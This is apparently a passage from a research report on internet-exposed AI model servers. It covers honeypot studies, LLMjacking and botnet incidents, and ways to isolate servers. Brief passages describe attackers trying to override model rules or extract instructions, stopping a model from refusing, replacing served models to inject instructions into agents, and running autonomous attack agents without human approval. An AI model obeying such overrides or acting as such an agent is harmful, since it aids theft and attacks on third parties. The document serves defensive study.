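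Exposure can also grow without operators becoming more careless. If the number of n8n installations doubled and operators secured them as well as before, the number of exposed ones would double too. Some n8n servers have to accept messages from outside, but a proxy can limit strangers to the webhook path, which receives those messages. Censys found that 67% of the exposed servers offered n8n's own port without a proxy in front, so most operators were not limiting access this way.

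### Why the exposed share is unknown

An internet scan can't determine what share of installations is exposed, because it can't count the total. It can't detect servers on loopback, behind a home router or inside a closed company network. With 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, the share would be 2% if there were a million installations and 0.2% if there were ten million.

Download counts are a poor substitute, because one person or build system may download a program many times and never use most of the copies again. Ray's 15 million monthly downloads do not represent 15 million clusters.

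Internet scans cannot measure how often a loopback default fails, because they do not count the total number of Ollama servers. They find only servers where the default was changed or bypassed, and miss those that it kept from being exposed. A scan could find thousands of exposed servers whether the default fails often or protects nearly everyone.

Companies that monitor their customers' cloud accounts could count both private and exposed installations. Wiz's figure for LiteLLM comes from this kind of monitoring. However, the exposed share would apply to organisations that pay for security monitoring, and probably not to hobbyists with rented GPUs. A vendor could also have its program report the address on which it listens, but many people run their own models to avoid sending information to a company.

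## Decoy servers and recorded attacks: what happens to an exposed server

Researchers put decoy servers online to learn what strangers do with an exposed server, because a scan shows that a server accepts connections but rarely what its visitors do. Published records consistently show that strangers arrive within hours and that most only ask what the server offers. A small minority run prompts, use the server to drive attack tools or try to take over the machine.

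Some victims of LLMjacking have received bills of up to $1 million. The attackers in those cases most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, which they can obtain without finding an open server.

### How a decoy model server works

InferD, the decoy that Hammouchi and Lenzini built, answers a stranger's prompt with a prepared reply, whereas an ordinary Ollama server would run the prompt through a model. It has 40 to 60 versions of an answer and 15 to 20 versions of a model list, and it varies details such as token counts so that replies are rarely identical. It records what the caller asked for but never loads a model, starts a program or calls a tool.

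The operating system also blocks new outgoing connections from the decoy, so attackers can't exploit a fault in InferD to relay attacks to other people. Hammouchi and Lenzini chose not to put a real model behind the decoy, partly because strangers could misuse the model. A single InferD server imitates 14 services. Nine are programs that people host themselves, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and OpenClaw, and the other five are online services that normally require a key or other credential.

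A decoy of this kind records what visitors attempt. It can't show whether an attack would have worked on a real server, and it misses attacks that arrive by another route, such as an altered software package.

Careful visitors can also recognise it by asking a question with a checkable answer, or by noticing that a reply took milliseconds when a real model would need seconds. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority of visitors to test whether the server can reason. But Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, found such tests common among visitors who wanted to use a model. The most frequent was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with new numbers each time so that a prepared answer would fail. A decoy like InferD may therefore drive away the visitors most likely to use a real server.

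### Eight weeks on one server

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on one machine between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the address. Over eight weeks InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Of these requests, 64% were for the model list or the server's root page.

Many of the addresses belonged to well-known scanning services. About 71% of all the addresses sent a single request, and together they accounted for only about 7% of the requests. The remaining 680 or so addresses sent an average of 33 each, so the number of requests is a poor guide to how many people are interested in a server.

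The most serious traffic was 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway, each carrying code written to steal credentials. They came from three addresses and used LiteLLM's connection test, which can start a program on a vulnerable gateway. Three days after the first version of the code appeared, the other two addresses sent a longer version that could also search Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes. Requests from all three addresses carried the same unusual name for the client software, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single operator.

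These requests made up 2.5% of the traffic and came from about 0.1% of the addresses. Neither figure measures the chance that a real gateway would lose its keys, because one successful request would have been enough to expose them, while all 601 would have failed on a gateway without the flaw.

InferD also contained planted keys, whose only purpose is to reveal a thief who tries them, but nobody tried them. This is little evidence of what thieves do with stolen keys, because Hammouchi and Lenzini had not placed any where criminals collect leaked credentials. They describe the eight weeks as a test of the instrument and make no claims about exposed servers in general, because they observed only one server for a short time.

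### Most requests are inventory

Vectoral, Lenhard's company, sells fraud detection and ran a larger network. From late October 2026, it put 14 decoys online that looked like badly configured Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Lenhard sorts the requests as follows:

| What the request did | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
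| Asked for model lists, versions or health checks | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looked for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Tried flaws in other software, or tried to use the decoy as a proxy | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Sent test questions or prompts | 5.8% | 630 |
| Tried to override the model's rules or extract its instructions | 1.8% | 32 |
| Looked for MCP servers and other agent tools | 1.4% | 2,161 |
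| Tried to change models or settings | 0.7% | 342 |

Only about 6% of the addresses asked for generated text, and many of those were just checking that the model worked. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. If Vectoral counted those requests as test questions, they make up about a quarter of that category. The client asked the model to begin its reply with "ROUTER_OK", so it may have belonged to a service that spreads prompts across many servers.

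The 342 addresses that sent requests to change something were more dangerous. About 40 requests were attempts to make the decoy create a model from a system file, such as the one where Linux keeps its password hashes. Similar attempts may explain the coded file paths that Rapid7 found on 55 real Ollama servers. Three senders tried to use the model-download function to scan the network behind the decoy.

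Others tried to replace the model that the decoy served. Lenhard warns that anyone who controls a server's answers can change the instructions it sends to an AI agent, and so attack users' computers. A private control interface would have stopped the attempts to change models, but not the prompts from 630 addresses.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs*. The sessions included two campaigns. In one, attackers tried to make servers contact addresses that the attackers controlled, partly through Ollama's model-download function. This campaign began in October and peaked over Christmas, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*. In the other, attackers requested more than 70 models to find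 misconfigured proxies that would give access to paid accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026).

Vectoral would probably have classed much of that second campaign as inventory or test questions, so GreyNoise's word "attack" covers more than attempts to break in. SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* places 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, between 28 December and 8 January, so a decoy that ran only in November would have recorded much less traffic.

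The records agree more closely on how soon the first requests arrive. Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, which covers another set of decoys, reports that attempts to exploit a server begin within hours of its appearance in scan results. Lenhard concludes that scanners find an open server "within minutes". That may be true of harmless scans, but Vectoral's published figures do not establish it. Even if attacks take hours to begin, someone who opens a port for an afternoon's test and plans to add a password the next day could be attacked before adding it.

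### Exposed servers that drive attack tools

An AI attack tool needs a model to plan its next step, and it can use someone else's exposed model server for free. The server normally keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the tool sends its full instructions and list of functions every time. Anyone monitoring the server can read them, which is why security firms can describe these tools in detail.

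*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a tool that used an open Ollama server that Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours on 12 June 2026 and another six and a half hours two days later. It asked the model to match programs on a target to known flaws, write code to exploit them and extract passwords from captured files. Its operator was still building it and added new stages during the first session. Some requests named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama does not provide, so the operator had apparently switched the tool from a paid service to a free server.

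Every target was on a private practice network, and some were fictitious applications. Clark accepts that the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, although its operator was still using the server without permission. The case is good evidence of LLMjacking but doesn't show an attack on anyone else.

Zenity Labs caught three operators on its Ollama and LiteLLM decoys in spring 2026. One sent the full instructions of Strix, an AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses, and directed it at the website of a French auction house. Zenity blocked the attempt. Another supplied definitions for 150 attack tools but no target. The third connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex to a decoy gateway that accepted a well-known placeholder key. That operator added instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, then sent only test messages such as "hello".

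Symantec, another security company, captured a more ambitious set of instructions for an agent in summer 2026. Markovic reports that the agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The request described about 74 tools. A day later, the decoy received a request from a second address to decode a script that would have installed a miner.

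The decoy did not run the instructions or the script. They are strong evidence of what the operators wanted, but a description of 74 tools doesn't prove that all of them existed or worked. Most of the decoy's other traffic, more than 127,000 requests in all, was reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files.

If such a tool succeeds, much of the harm falls on people unconnected to the model server. The server's owner loses computing time, while the auction house may lose customer data. An owner who accepts the risk of a slow machine is unlikely to consider the auction house's loss, so vendors have a reason to set safer defaults even where their own users are content with the old ones.

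### Access for resale

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal operation that finds exposed model servers, checks that they work and sells access to them. These checks may explain some of the test questions in Vectoral's records, since a reseller has to know which models a server actually runs and whether it is still online.

Pillar Security, where both researchers work, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel (2026) attribute the sessions to several groups, one of which was looking for MCP servers, though news reports often link the total to the resale operation. Techzine reports that MCP activity made up 60% of the attack traffic by the end of January. The session count therefore does not measure how many servers the resellers took over or how many customers they had.

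### PoeLLM: a botnet on real servers

PoeLLM provides better evidence of harm because its victims were real servers. The malicious program mines cryptocurrency on the machines it infects and uses them to look for new victims. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it had been spreading since April 2026. The research is by Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen.

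PoeLLM targeted document-conversion servers as well as the AI servers that headlines mentioned. From May, the attacker scanned mostly for port 3000, the default for the PDF converter Gotenberg, and port 4000, the default for LiteLLM. In the sample that Black Lotus Labs analysed, the attack on LiteLLM exploited the connection test, as the credential thieves on InferD did. LiteLLM had released a fix for that flaw in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*.

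The figure of 3,400 can't be used as a count of hijacked model servers. Black Lotus Labs believes that most victims ran vulnerable versions of AI programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama, but Markovic doesn't describe a way into Ollama, and Ollama's usual port was not one of the two main ports in the scans. Hundreds of victims ran Gotenberg or Gitea, a program for managing source code. The researchers first found the botnet through Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices.

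Keeping LiteLLM's control interface private would have blocked the known route into it, even on servers without the fix. Limiting outgoing connections could also have helped. An infected machine finds the attacker's current control server by reading a poem on GitHub, in which four words stand for the four numbers in the server's address. The attacker can change those words at any time, so a list of known bad addresses soon goes out of date. A list of permitted addresses would work better because it would exclude the control server even if it included GitHub.

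In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs calls the infected servers "a private army of AI-enabled proxies", which describes what the attacker could do with them. Black Lotus Labs had confirmed only scanning and mining, and was still investigating whether the attacker had done anything else.

### Where the million-dollar bills come from

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported the largest losses in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one thief made more than 500,000 model requests in under eight hours. In another case, a reseller offered unlimited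 use of advanced models for about $60 a month while the victim received almost $1 million in charges.

The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that these attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, including account keys, GitHub tokens and active login sessions. Some found model keys in public code repositories. In several incidents, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had never used. Most did not start from an open model server, and a safer default in Ollama or vLLM could not have protected an organisation that ran neither.

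Mandiant also lists publicly exposed model endpoints among the attackers' targets, but news reports do not break down the losses by attack route. The $1 million figure therefore can't be applied to a typical open server.

A server that runs models on its own hardware can answer only a limited number of requests from strangers. By default, Ollama answers one request at a time for each model. If each answer took five seconds, a server with one model could answer 5,760 requests in eight hours, about 1% of the number in Mandiant's case. Shivam (2026) describes a case from the security firm CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, far more than such a server could answer.

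Sysdig's often-repeated estimate of $46,000 a day dates from 2024 and is a modelled worst case for a stolen cloud account. Clark does not report that anyone lost that amount through an open Ollama server.

The two kinds of LLMjacking overlap when an exposed server gives access to a paid account, as with the LiteLLM gateway in Gund and Maniath's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) or an Ollama server signed in to cloud models. Default isolation could prevent these losses, but it doesn't protect a key that an employee publishes on GitHub. Spending caps and per-model limits, which Sugue lists among Mandiant's recommendations, reduce the damage in either case.

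### Estimating the chance of harm

The decoy studies and incident reports don't show what share of servers left open for a given time, such as a month, suffer misuse or a break-in. Calculating that share requires the number of servers harmed and the number exposed, both from the same population over the same period, and none of these sources provides both.

Judging by the decoys, a server on a well-known port will almost certainly receive probes within a day. If it runs prompts for anyone, strangers will probably use it within a month. The 630 addresses that sent prompts to Vectoral's 14 decoys amount to at least 45 per decoy on average, although Lenhard doesn't report how evenly they were spread. Strangers' use can range from asking a riddle to running an attack tool for fifteen hours.

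Evidence from real servers is harder to convert into a risk. PoeLLM's 3,400 victims equal about 1.3% of the 267,915 servers with AI-related software that Censys counted in July 2026, but this is not an infection rate, because some victims ran unrelated software, the botnet grew over six months, and Black Lotus Labs may not have seen every infection. The risk was probably much higher than 1.3% for an exposed LiteLLM server without the April fix, and much lower for an updated one with a login. Rapid7 found suspicious entries on 54.8% of open Ollama servers, which is closer to a rate, but the entries had accumulated over an unknown time.

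Most of these sources also sell protection. This probably affects which cases they publish more than the raw counts, since two academics with one server and a company with 14 servers both found that inventory was the most common activity. Sysdig and Zenity had much more reason to describe their most striking visitors than dull ones. Mandiant's figures come from incidents it was hired to handle, so they leave out organisations that exposed a server and lost nothing.

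A hosting company could produce a better estimate by following a random sample of its customers' real model servers for several months, with their consent. The sample would include some open servers and some behind a login, and the company would ask the owners what each incident had cost. Decoy operators can't do this, because their servers have no real users, data or bills.

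## Remote access for a research team: the private routes and their costs

SSH tunnels, VPNs, private mesh networks and authenticating proxies let a research team use its servers from several places while keeping unauthorized users out. Each takes more work than opening a port. Whether that work is worthwhile depends mainly on which credentials an attacker could find on the servers.

Consider an invented team of eight researchers, five in an office, two at a partner university and one at home. They rent two machines with public addresses and four GPUs each. Ray spreads jobs over both machines, which exchange data through the hosting company's private network. The team has five needs:

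| Need | Who connects, and how often | What fails if the server listens only on loopback |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks | All eight researchers, for hours a day | A laptop's browser can't open the notebook |
| Job dashboard | All eight, several times a day | Nobody can check or submit jobs from a laptop |
| Model for an application | A program on the office's web server, day and night | Every request fails |
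| Metrics | A monitoring program, every 15 seconds | The graphs go blank and alerts stop |
| Outside help | An engineer from another company, a few days a year | The engineer can't see the failing job |

Notebooks are harder to share than they appear in the table. Jupyter's documentation describes a single-user server and includes the warning "This is not the multi-user server you are looking for". The eight researchers therefore need either eight notebook servers, each on its own port, or a different product that supports multiple users.

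Collecting and viewing Ray's metrics requires connections in several directions. According to Ray's dashboard documentation, the monitoring program Prometheus must reach every Ray machine. The head node must reach both Prometheus and Grafana, which draws the graphs, and each researcher's browser must reach Grafana. If Prometheus and Grafana run in the office, a route from laptops to the GPU machines provides only some of these connections.

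### SSH tunnels

An SSH tunnel carries a connection inside an ordinary remote login:

1. A researcher logs in to the GPU machine over SSH, using a private key stored on the laptop.
2. The SSH program starts listening on a port on the laptop's own loopback address.
3. The researcher opens that local port in a browser, and SSH encrypts the request and sends it through the login connection.
4. The GPU machine decrypts the request and passes it to the notebook or dashboard on its own loopback address.

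With an SSH tunnel, the server keeps its loopback default, and the only open port is the SSH port the team already uses to manage the machines. This suits one person with one notebook. BLOPIG's *Working with Jupyter notebook on a remote server*, a guide from a research group's blog, recommends a tunnel because a researcher can set up the notebook once and then reach it from any browser through the tunnel.

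Port forwarding is less convenient for a group. In *Proper way to serve the Dashboard*, Mark wanted colleagues to reach a Ray dashboard easily and called port forwarding "not realistic in enterprise scenarios". Someone replied that it was "a super easy way" to reach a remote port, but added that most people either opened the address directly or used a proxy. Forwarding is easy for someone who has an SSH account and knows which port to choose, but a manager who only wants to see whether a job has finished may lack both the account and the knowledge.

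Tunnels also become less reliable when they pass through an intermediate machine. In *Ray dashboard shows only briefly with double SSH hop*, a user's tunnel worked while the head node had a public address. When it had only a private address, the user connected through a second machine, and the dashboard appeared for about a second before the screen went blank. A university user in *Dashboard won't work with on-premise cluster* also needed two logins and got the dashboard working on a laptop but not on a PC. These threads show ways that tunnels fail but don't establish how often they do.

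Some people give up on the private setting. A user in *How to access ray dashboard* had doubts about security but made the dashboard accept all incoming traffic because nothing else had worked. The user still needed a tunnel to reach the machine from outside, so the dashboard was probably open only to others on the cluster's network.

An application can't log in again when its tunnel drops, so the team needs another program to monitor the connection. Axiomantic documents a tool that opens tunnels to a rented GPU machine, sends a signal every 60 seconds to keep them alive, and records which tunnel is running. The tool also turns off SSH's check of the server's identity, which lets it connect to a newly rented machine without a person's approval. However, an attacker who can intercept the connection could then pose as the GPU machine and read the prompts.

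The outside engineer would need an account on the GPU machine. Unless the team restricts it, that account also lets the engineer run commands there and reach every service listening on loopback.

### VPNs

A VPN (virtual private network) puts distant computers on one private network. In the usual company arrangement, everyone connects through a gateway:

1. The gateway listens on a public address.
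2. A program on the researcher's laptop proves who is connecting, with a key or a password.
3. The gateway gives the laptop a private address and carries its encrypted traffic into the private network.
4. The GPU machines accept connections from that network and refuse all others.

One VPN can meet all five needs, and the office's web server and monitoring program can stay connected permanently. But the notebook, dashboard and model servers can no longer listen only on loopback. Each must listen on its machine's private address, not on all interfaces.

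The encryption itself adds too little delay to notice when working in a notebook. In *Lightweight Security for Private Networks*, Djuitcheu, Sergeev and colleagues (2025) tested VPNs in a German factory where outside companies connect to their equipment over a private 5G network. The average round trip took 7.81 milliseconds without a VPN, 10.04 with WireGuard and 10.70 with IPsec.

A VPN can slow large downloads. On the factory's mobile network, download speed fell from as much as 600 Mbit/s to about 340 with WireGuard at one packet size and 480 at another. At those speeds, a 100 GB dataset would take 22 minutes without the VPN and between 28 and 39 minutes with it. The factory's network differs from an office connection, so the team should test its own.

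Users complain more than these delays would suggest. Tailscale's *The State of Zero Trust 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,000 IT, security and engineering workers in the United States and Canada. Of these, 35% cited delay as a problem with their current VPN and 24% cited limited throughput, while 10% said it worked well. A likely reason is that if the gateway is in another country, traffic between a laptop and a nearby GPU machine may have to travel there and back.

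In the same survey, 83% reported getting around security controls, and about a quarter reported exposing a public endpoint, which isolation is meant to prevent. Tailscale presents the 83% as people who admitted bypassing controls themselves. ISC2 (2025), a professional body for security workers, at one point describes them as people whose organisations had seen at least one workaround used or attempted, which would make the habit look less common. Tailscale also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a replacement for traditional VPNs. The survey is still reasonable evidence that people avoid slow or awkward controls, but poor evidence of how many servers they expose.

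### Private mesh networks

A mesh network connects machines directly instead of sending all their traffic through one gateway. Tailscale is a common example. Tailscale's *Connection types* describes the process:

1. Each laptop and server runs Tailscale's program, which stays connected to a nearby relay server.
2. When a laptop contacts a GPU machine, the first messages pass through a relay, and the two machines exchange the details they need for a direct connection.
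3. Both machines send traffic towards each other, so that their routers accept what arrives as replies.
4. If this works, the connection becomes direct. If it fails, the traffic continues through a relay that either Tailscale or the team runs.

Tailscale encrypts traffic end to end on both direct and relayed connections, which differ mainly in speed. In the company's examples, messages between one pair of machines took 50 to 282 milliseconds through a Tailscale relay. Messages between another pair took 40 milliseconds through Tailscale's relay but only about 4 milliseconds through a relay in the same private network. These are sample readings, not typical values.

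The invented team should get direct connections because, according to Tailscale's *Device connectivity*, two machines should connect directly whenever either has its own public address. Two computers behind restrictive routers usually need a relay. GPU machines that share a cloud company's outgoing gateway may also need one. Tailscale suggests giving those machines public addresses and allowing one port, but the team would then need a firewall to block the other ports.

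*Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from IPFS, a file-sharing network. Across more than 4.4 million results, two computers behind routers connected directly about 70% of the time. This figure leaves out cases where an earlier step failed, so the full success rate is lower. For half of the successful connections, the round trip took at most 70% as long as it had through a relay, while for about 10% it took longer. IPFS uses a different method from Tailscale, and its users' task is harder because they have no rented server with a public address.

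A mesh can also change speed without warning. According to Tailscale's *Poor performance between tailnet devices*, a direct connection may take a long time to form or may revert to a relay, so a dashboard that loaded quickly in the morning could be slow in the afternoon even if nobody had changed a setting. Traffic between the two GPU machines should stay off the mesh because WireGuard reached only 6.8% of full network speed in the cloud test reported in *Benchmarking tunnel and encryption methodologies in cloud environments* (2022).

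In Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025), chief executive Avery Pennarun advises AI companies, "Don't put your private API servers on the public internet". The advice supports Tailscale's sales, but it suits this team because the public doesn't need any of the five services.

### Authenticating proxies

With an authenticating proxy, people use an ordinary web address and a login:

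1. The engineer opens the address in a browser.
2. The proxy asks the engineer to sign in, often through an existing work account.
3. The proxy checks whether that person may use the requested service.
4. If so, it passes the request to the dashboard, which can remain on loopback if the proxy runs on the same machine.

This route is the easiest for outsiders because they have nothing to install. AWS's *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission* describes a ready-made version that replaces port forwarding with a browser link tied to each user's identity. Programs can't fill in a login page, so the application needs a key. Prometheus may need one too, and Ray can attach login details to the requests its dashboard sends to Prometheus.

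Behind the proxy, Ray's dashboard needs a slash at the end of its address, or its requests go to the wrong place. Ray also gives users the head node's own address unless someone configures the public one, so a researcher may follow a link that doesn't work. If a server exempts local connections from its login, as OpenClaw did, a proxy on the same machine can let strangers skip the login too.

A login at the proxy does not limit what someone can do inside Ray, so an engineer invited to examine one job could run code on both machines. The engineer might also find cloud keys and database passwords, which Ray users commonly put in a job's settings. Ray hides these values from browsers, but its command-line tools and Python library still show them in plain text.

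### Comparing the routes

| Route | Set-up work | Added delay | Common failure | Unattended programs | Outside engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH tunnel | A key for each person and a forwarding rule for each port | Usually small | The session ends, or a second login step fails | Need a tool that restarts the tunnel | Needs an account on the machine |
| VPN | A gateway, and a program on each device | About 2 ms in the factory test; more through a distant gateway | A gateway fault cuts off everyone | Can stay connected | Needs the program, and rules that limit access |
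| Mesh network | A program and access rules for each device | Small if direct; sometimes over 200 ms in the relayed examples | The connection falls back to a slow relay | Can stay connected | Needs the program, and rules that limit access |
| Authenticating proxy | A name, a certificate, a sign-in service and rules for each page | Usually small if the proxy is near the server | A wrong path or login header | Need a key | Needs only a browser |

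For this team, a mesh network is probably the best main route, because it serves people, the application and monitoring without a gateway to maintain. A proxy reachable only through the mesh would add individual logins for the dashboard. Two researchers with one machine might reasonably choose SSH and avoid the extra software.

Teams often forget to remove access when someone leaves. In Tailscale's survey, 68% of respondents said they had kept some access to a former employer's systems after leaving. With WireGuard, deleting a device's key and reloading the settings blocks that device at once. Ray's token is much harder to withdraw from one person because everyone shares it.

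### Attacks on the gateway itself

A VPN gateway must accept connections from the internet, so it is an exposed server too. In a 2026 alert about a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler products, NHS England described VPNs as "internet-facing by design" and highly attractive to attackers. Researchers had already recorded attempts to exploit the flaw on decoy servers.

Other attackers bypassed the VPN login. NHS England also warned of a flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' VPN, that let attackers connect without logging in. Attackers were already using the flaw, and NHS England judged further attacks "almost certain". In June 2026, Check Point disclosed attacks on its VPN products through an outdated method of agreeing encryption keys. The attackers, whom Check Point identified as the ransomware group Qilin, could connect without knowing the password, according to Privacy Guides' *Ransomware Gang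 Exploiting Legacy VPN Protocol in US Federal Agencies* (2026). The known targets were a few dozen organisations.

A related campaign affected Cisco's SD-WAN appliances, which manage links between offices and are not remote-access VPNs. CyberScoop reports that attackers bypassed the login, then installed an older software version with a known flaw that gave them full control. The first known attacks went undiscovered for about three years. CISA called the risk to federal agencies "unacceptable", according to The Record. *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances*, an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NZ), advises customers to put the appliances' control components behind a firewall, which suggests that a product used to isolate a network may also need to be isolated.

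These cases are a good reason to require a login on every server behind a VPN, but a weaker reason to reject VPNs, because the attackers needed a flaw in the gateway and would need none to get into an open server. A small team can also avoid large appliances by using WireGuard. Djuitcheu and colleagues report that it has about 4,000 lines of code, compared with more than 100,000 for IPsec programs. Attackers therefore have less code to search for flaws, though someone still has to install updates promptly.

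Tunnels can also expose a server by mistake. An older version of Ray's documentation gave Kubernetes users a port-forwarding command that listened on all of their machine's network interfaces. On a rented machine with no firewall, a command meant to give one person access would have opened the dashboard to everyone. Ray's maintainers have since removed that setting from the example. We don't know how many people used the command, but the internet scans found at least one similar case, in which strangers could reach a laptop's command-line tool through a Tailscale address.

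### When isolation pays for itself

Suppose the team considers leaving its Ray dashboard open to save effort. Whether isolation is cheaper depends on the chance of a theft and on what the thief would take. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- The eight GPUs are worth $3.50 an hour each. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 at $3 to $4.
- A thief uses all eight for a week before anyone notices.
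- Isolation takes 44 hours of staff time a year at $100 an hour, or $4,400.
- Isolation prevents every such theft, and there is at most one a year.

The stolen computing time is worth 8 × $3.50 × 24 = $672 a day, or $4,704 a week. Isolation pays for itself when its yearly cost is less than the chance of a theft multiplied by the loss. The break-even chance is therefore the cost divided by the loss:

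$4,400 ÷ $4,704 = 94%

Counting just the lost computing time, isolating the dashboard is worth the cost only if the team thinks a theft is almost certain. If the thief took 60% of the GPUs, as the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers usually tried to do, the loss would be $2,822, which is less than isolation would cost. The loss might be even smaller if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, since the team had already paid for them.

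Stored credentials change the result:

| Assumed damage from stolen credentials | Total loss | Break-even chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,704 | 94% |
| $5,000 | $9,704 | 45% |
| $50,000 | $54,704 | 8% |
| $1 million | $1,004,704 | 0.4% |

The number of GPUs and the length of the theft limit the loss of computing time, but not the loss from a stolen cloud key, which the thief can use to rent other machines, copy databases or run up charges on model accounts. The key can also keep working after the team has cleaned the GPU machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz found attackers on Ray clusters searching for Amazon cloud credentials but give no cost for the damage. The $50,000 is therefore a guess, and the $1 million comes from Mandiant's worst cases, most of which did not begin with an open model server.

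Nobody has measured the yearly chance of theft for an open Ray dashboard. Given the repeated attack campaigns against Ray, it seems likely to exceed 8% but much less likely to exceed 94%. A team that keeps long-lived keys off its GPU machines and sets firm spending limits could reduce the potential damage and weaken the financial case for isolation. It would still have to consider the value of its data and the harm that a hijacked server could do to other people.

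Daily inconvenience matters almost as much as credentials. If each of the eight researchers lost two minutes a day to reconnecting, the team would lose about 61 hours over 230 working days, worth $6,100. That is more than the assumed cost of isolation, and it would raise the 8% threshold to 19%. A route that reconnects by itself may justify several extra hours of set-up.

### Isolation to protect model weights

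AI companies that keep their best models private risk losing much more than GPU time, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. According to Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the attackers it covers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government operations.

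Anthropic has adopted one of the stricter measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are so large that a low limit makes them slow to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. A 1,000 GB model would take about 13 minutes to copy at 10 Gbit/s, but more than nine days at 10 Mbit/s. (These speeds are illustrative, not Anthropic's settings.) Anthropic wrote that it expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that it had not yet done so.

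In a May 2025 report, Anthropic also listed controls on the software that staff computers may run and a requirement that two people approve certain actions. It aimed these measures at attackers other than governments. Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind that report (Anthropic, 2026), so the measures may have changed.

The bandwidth limits created work for staff, who had to find out which data left Anthropic's internal systems and why. The company says this work also improved its ability to detect attacks. It does not quantify the work or any delay to research.

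The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, describing a network with no outside connections. Inside it, machines that handle the most sensitive weights sit in separate enclaves, each in a single building, with hardware that caps outgoing data. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft, this does not mean they endorse all of it. The standard is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

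The invented team could not work this way. The researcher at home would have to travel to a secured facility, and the outside engineer could not connect remotely. Inside an enclave, all code would need testing and approval before it ran, which would slow the small, frequent changes that research involves. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues keep many experiments outside the enclaves, but work that needs the weights themselves, such as training or studying a model's internal workings, must stay inside.

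Training across several sites would suffer most. Sites would have to move any data above the outgoing limit between enclaves on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training infeasible. They speculatively suggest that sites could exchange training updates by disk once a day, but they list the problem as an open question and ask for better ideas.

Data caps also do little to protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods that make models better, some of which a person could reveal in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Protecting those methods means limiting what researchers may tell one another, and no network setting can remove that burden. RAND does not recommend one level for everyone and leaves each organisation to weigh the protection against its drawbacks.

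## MongoDB, Redis and Jupyter: what changed when defaults changed

MongoDB, Redis and Jupyter Notebook all once shipped without a login. MongoDB and Redis are databases, and Jupyter Notebook runs code that people write in a browser. Their developers adopted safer defaults between 2014 and 2017, and those changes are the closest thing to an experiment on default isolation.

The best evidence on the effect of changing defaults comes from Jupyter, because a 2021 scan compared open servers by version and found that few of them ran recent releases. The evidence for MongoDB and Redis is mostly raw counts of open servers, which publicity, attacks and growth in use also affected. Containers undid much of the protection from the new defaults in MongoDB and Redis, which depended on network addresses.

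| Program | Old default | New default | Version and date | What a user on another machine saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | All interfaces, no login | Loopback only, still no login | Main Linux packages: 2.6.0 (2014); all builds: 3.6 (late 2017) | "Connection refused" |
| Redis | All interfaces, no password | Replies to outside connections with an error until the operator sets a password or a bind address | 3.2 (2016) | An error explaining the refusal |
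| Jupyter Notebook | No login | A random token, created at each start | 4.3 (December 2016) | A login page |

### MongoDB: loopback in every build

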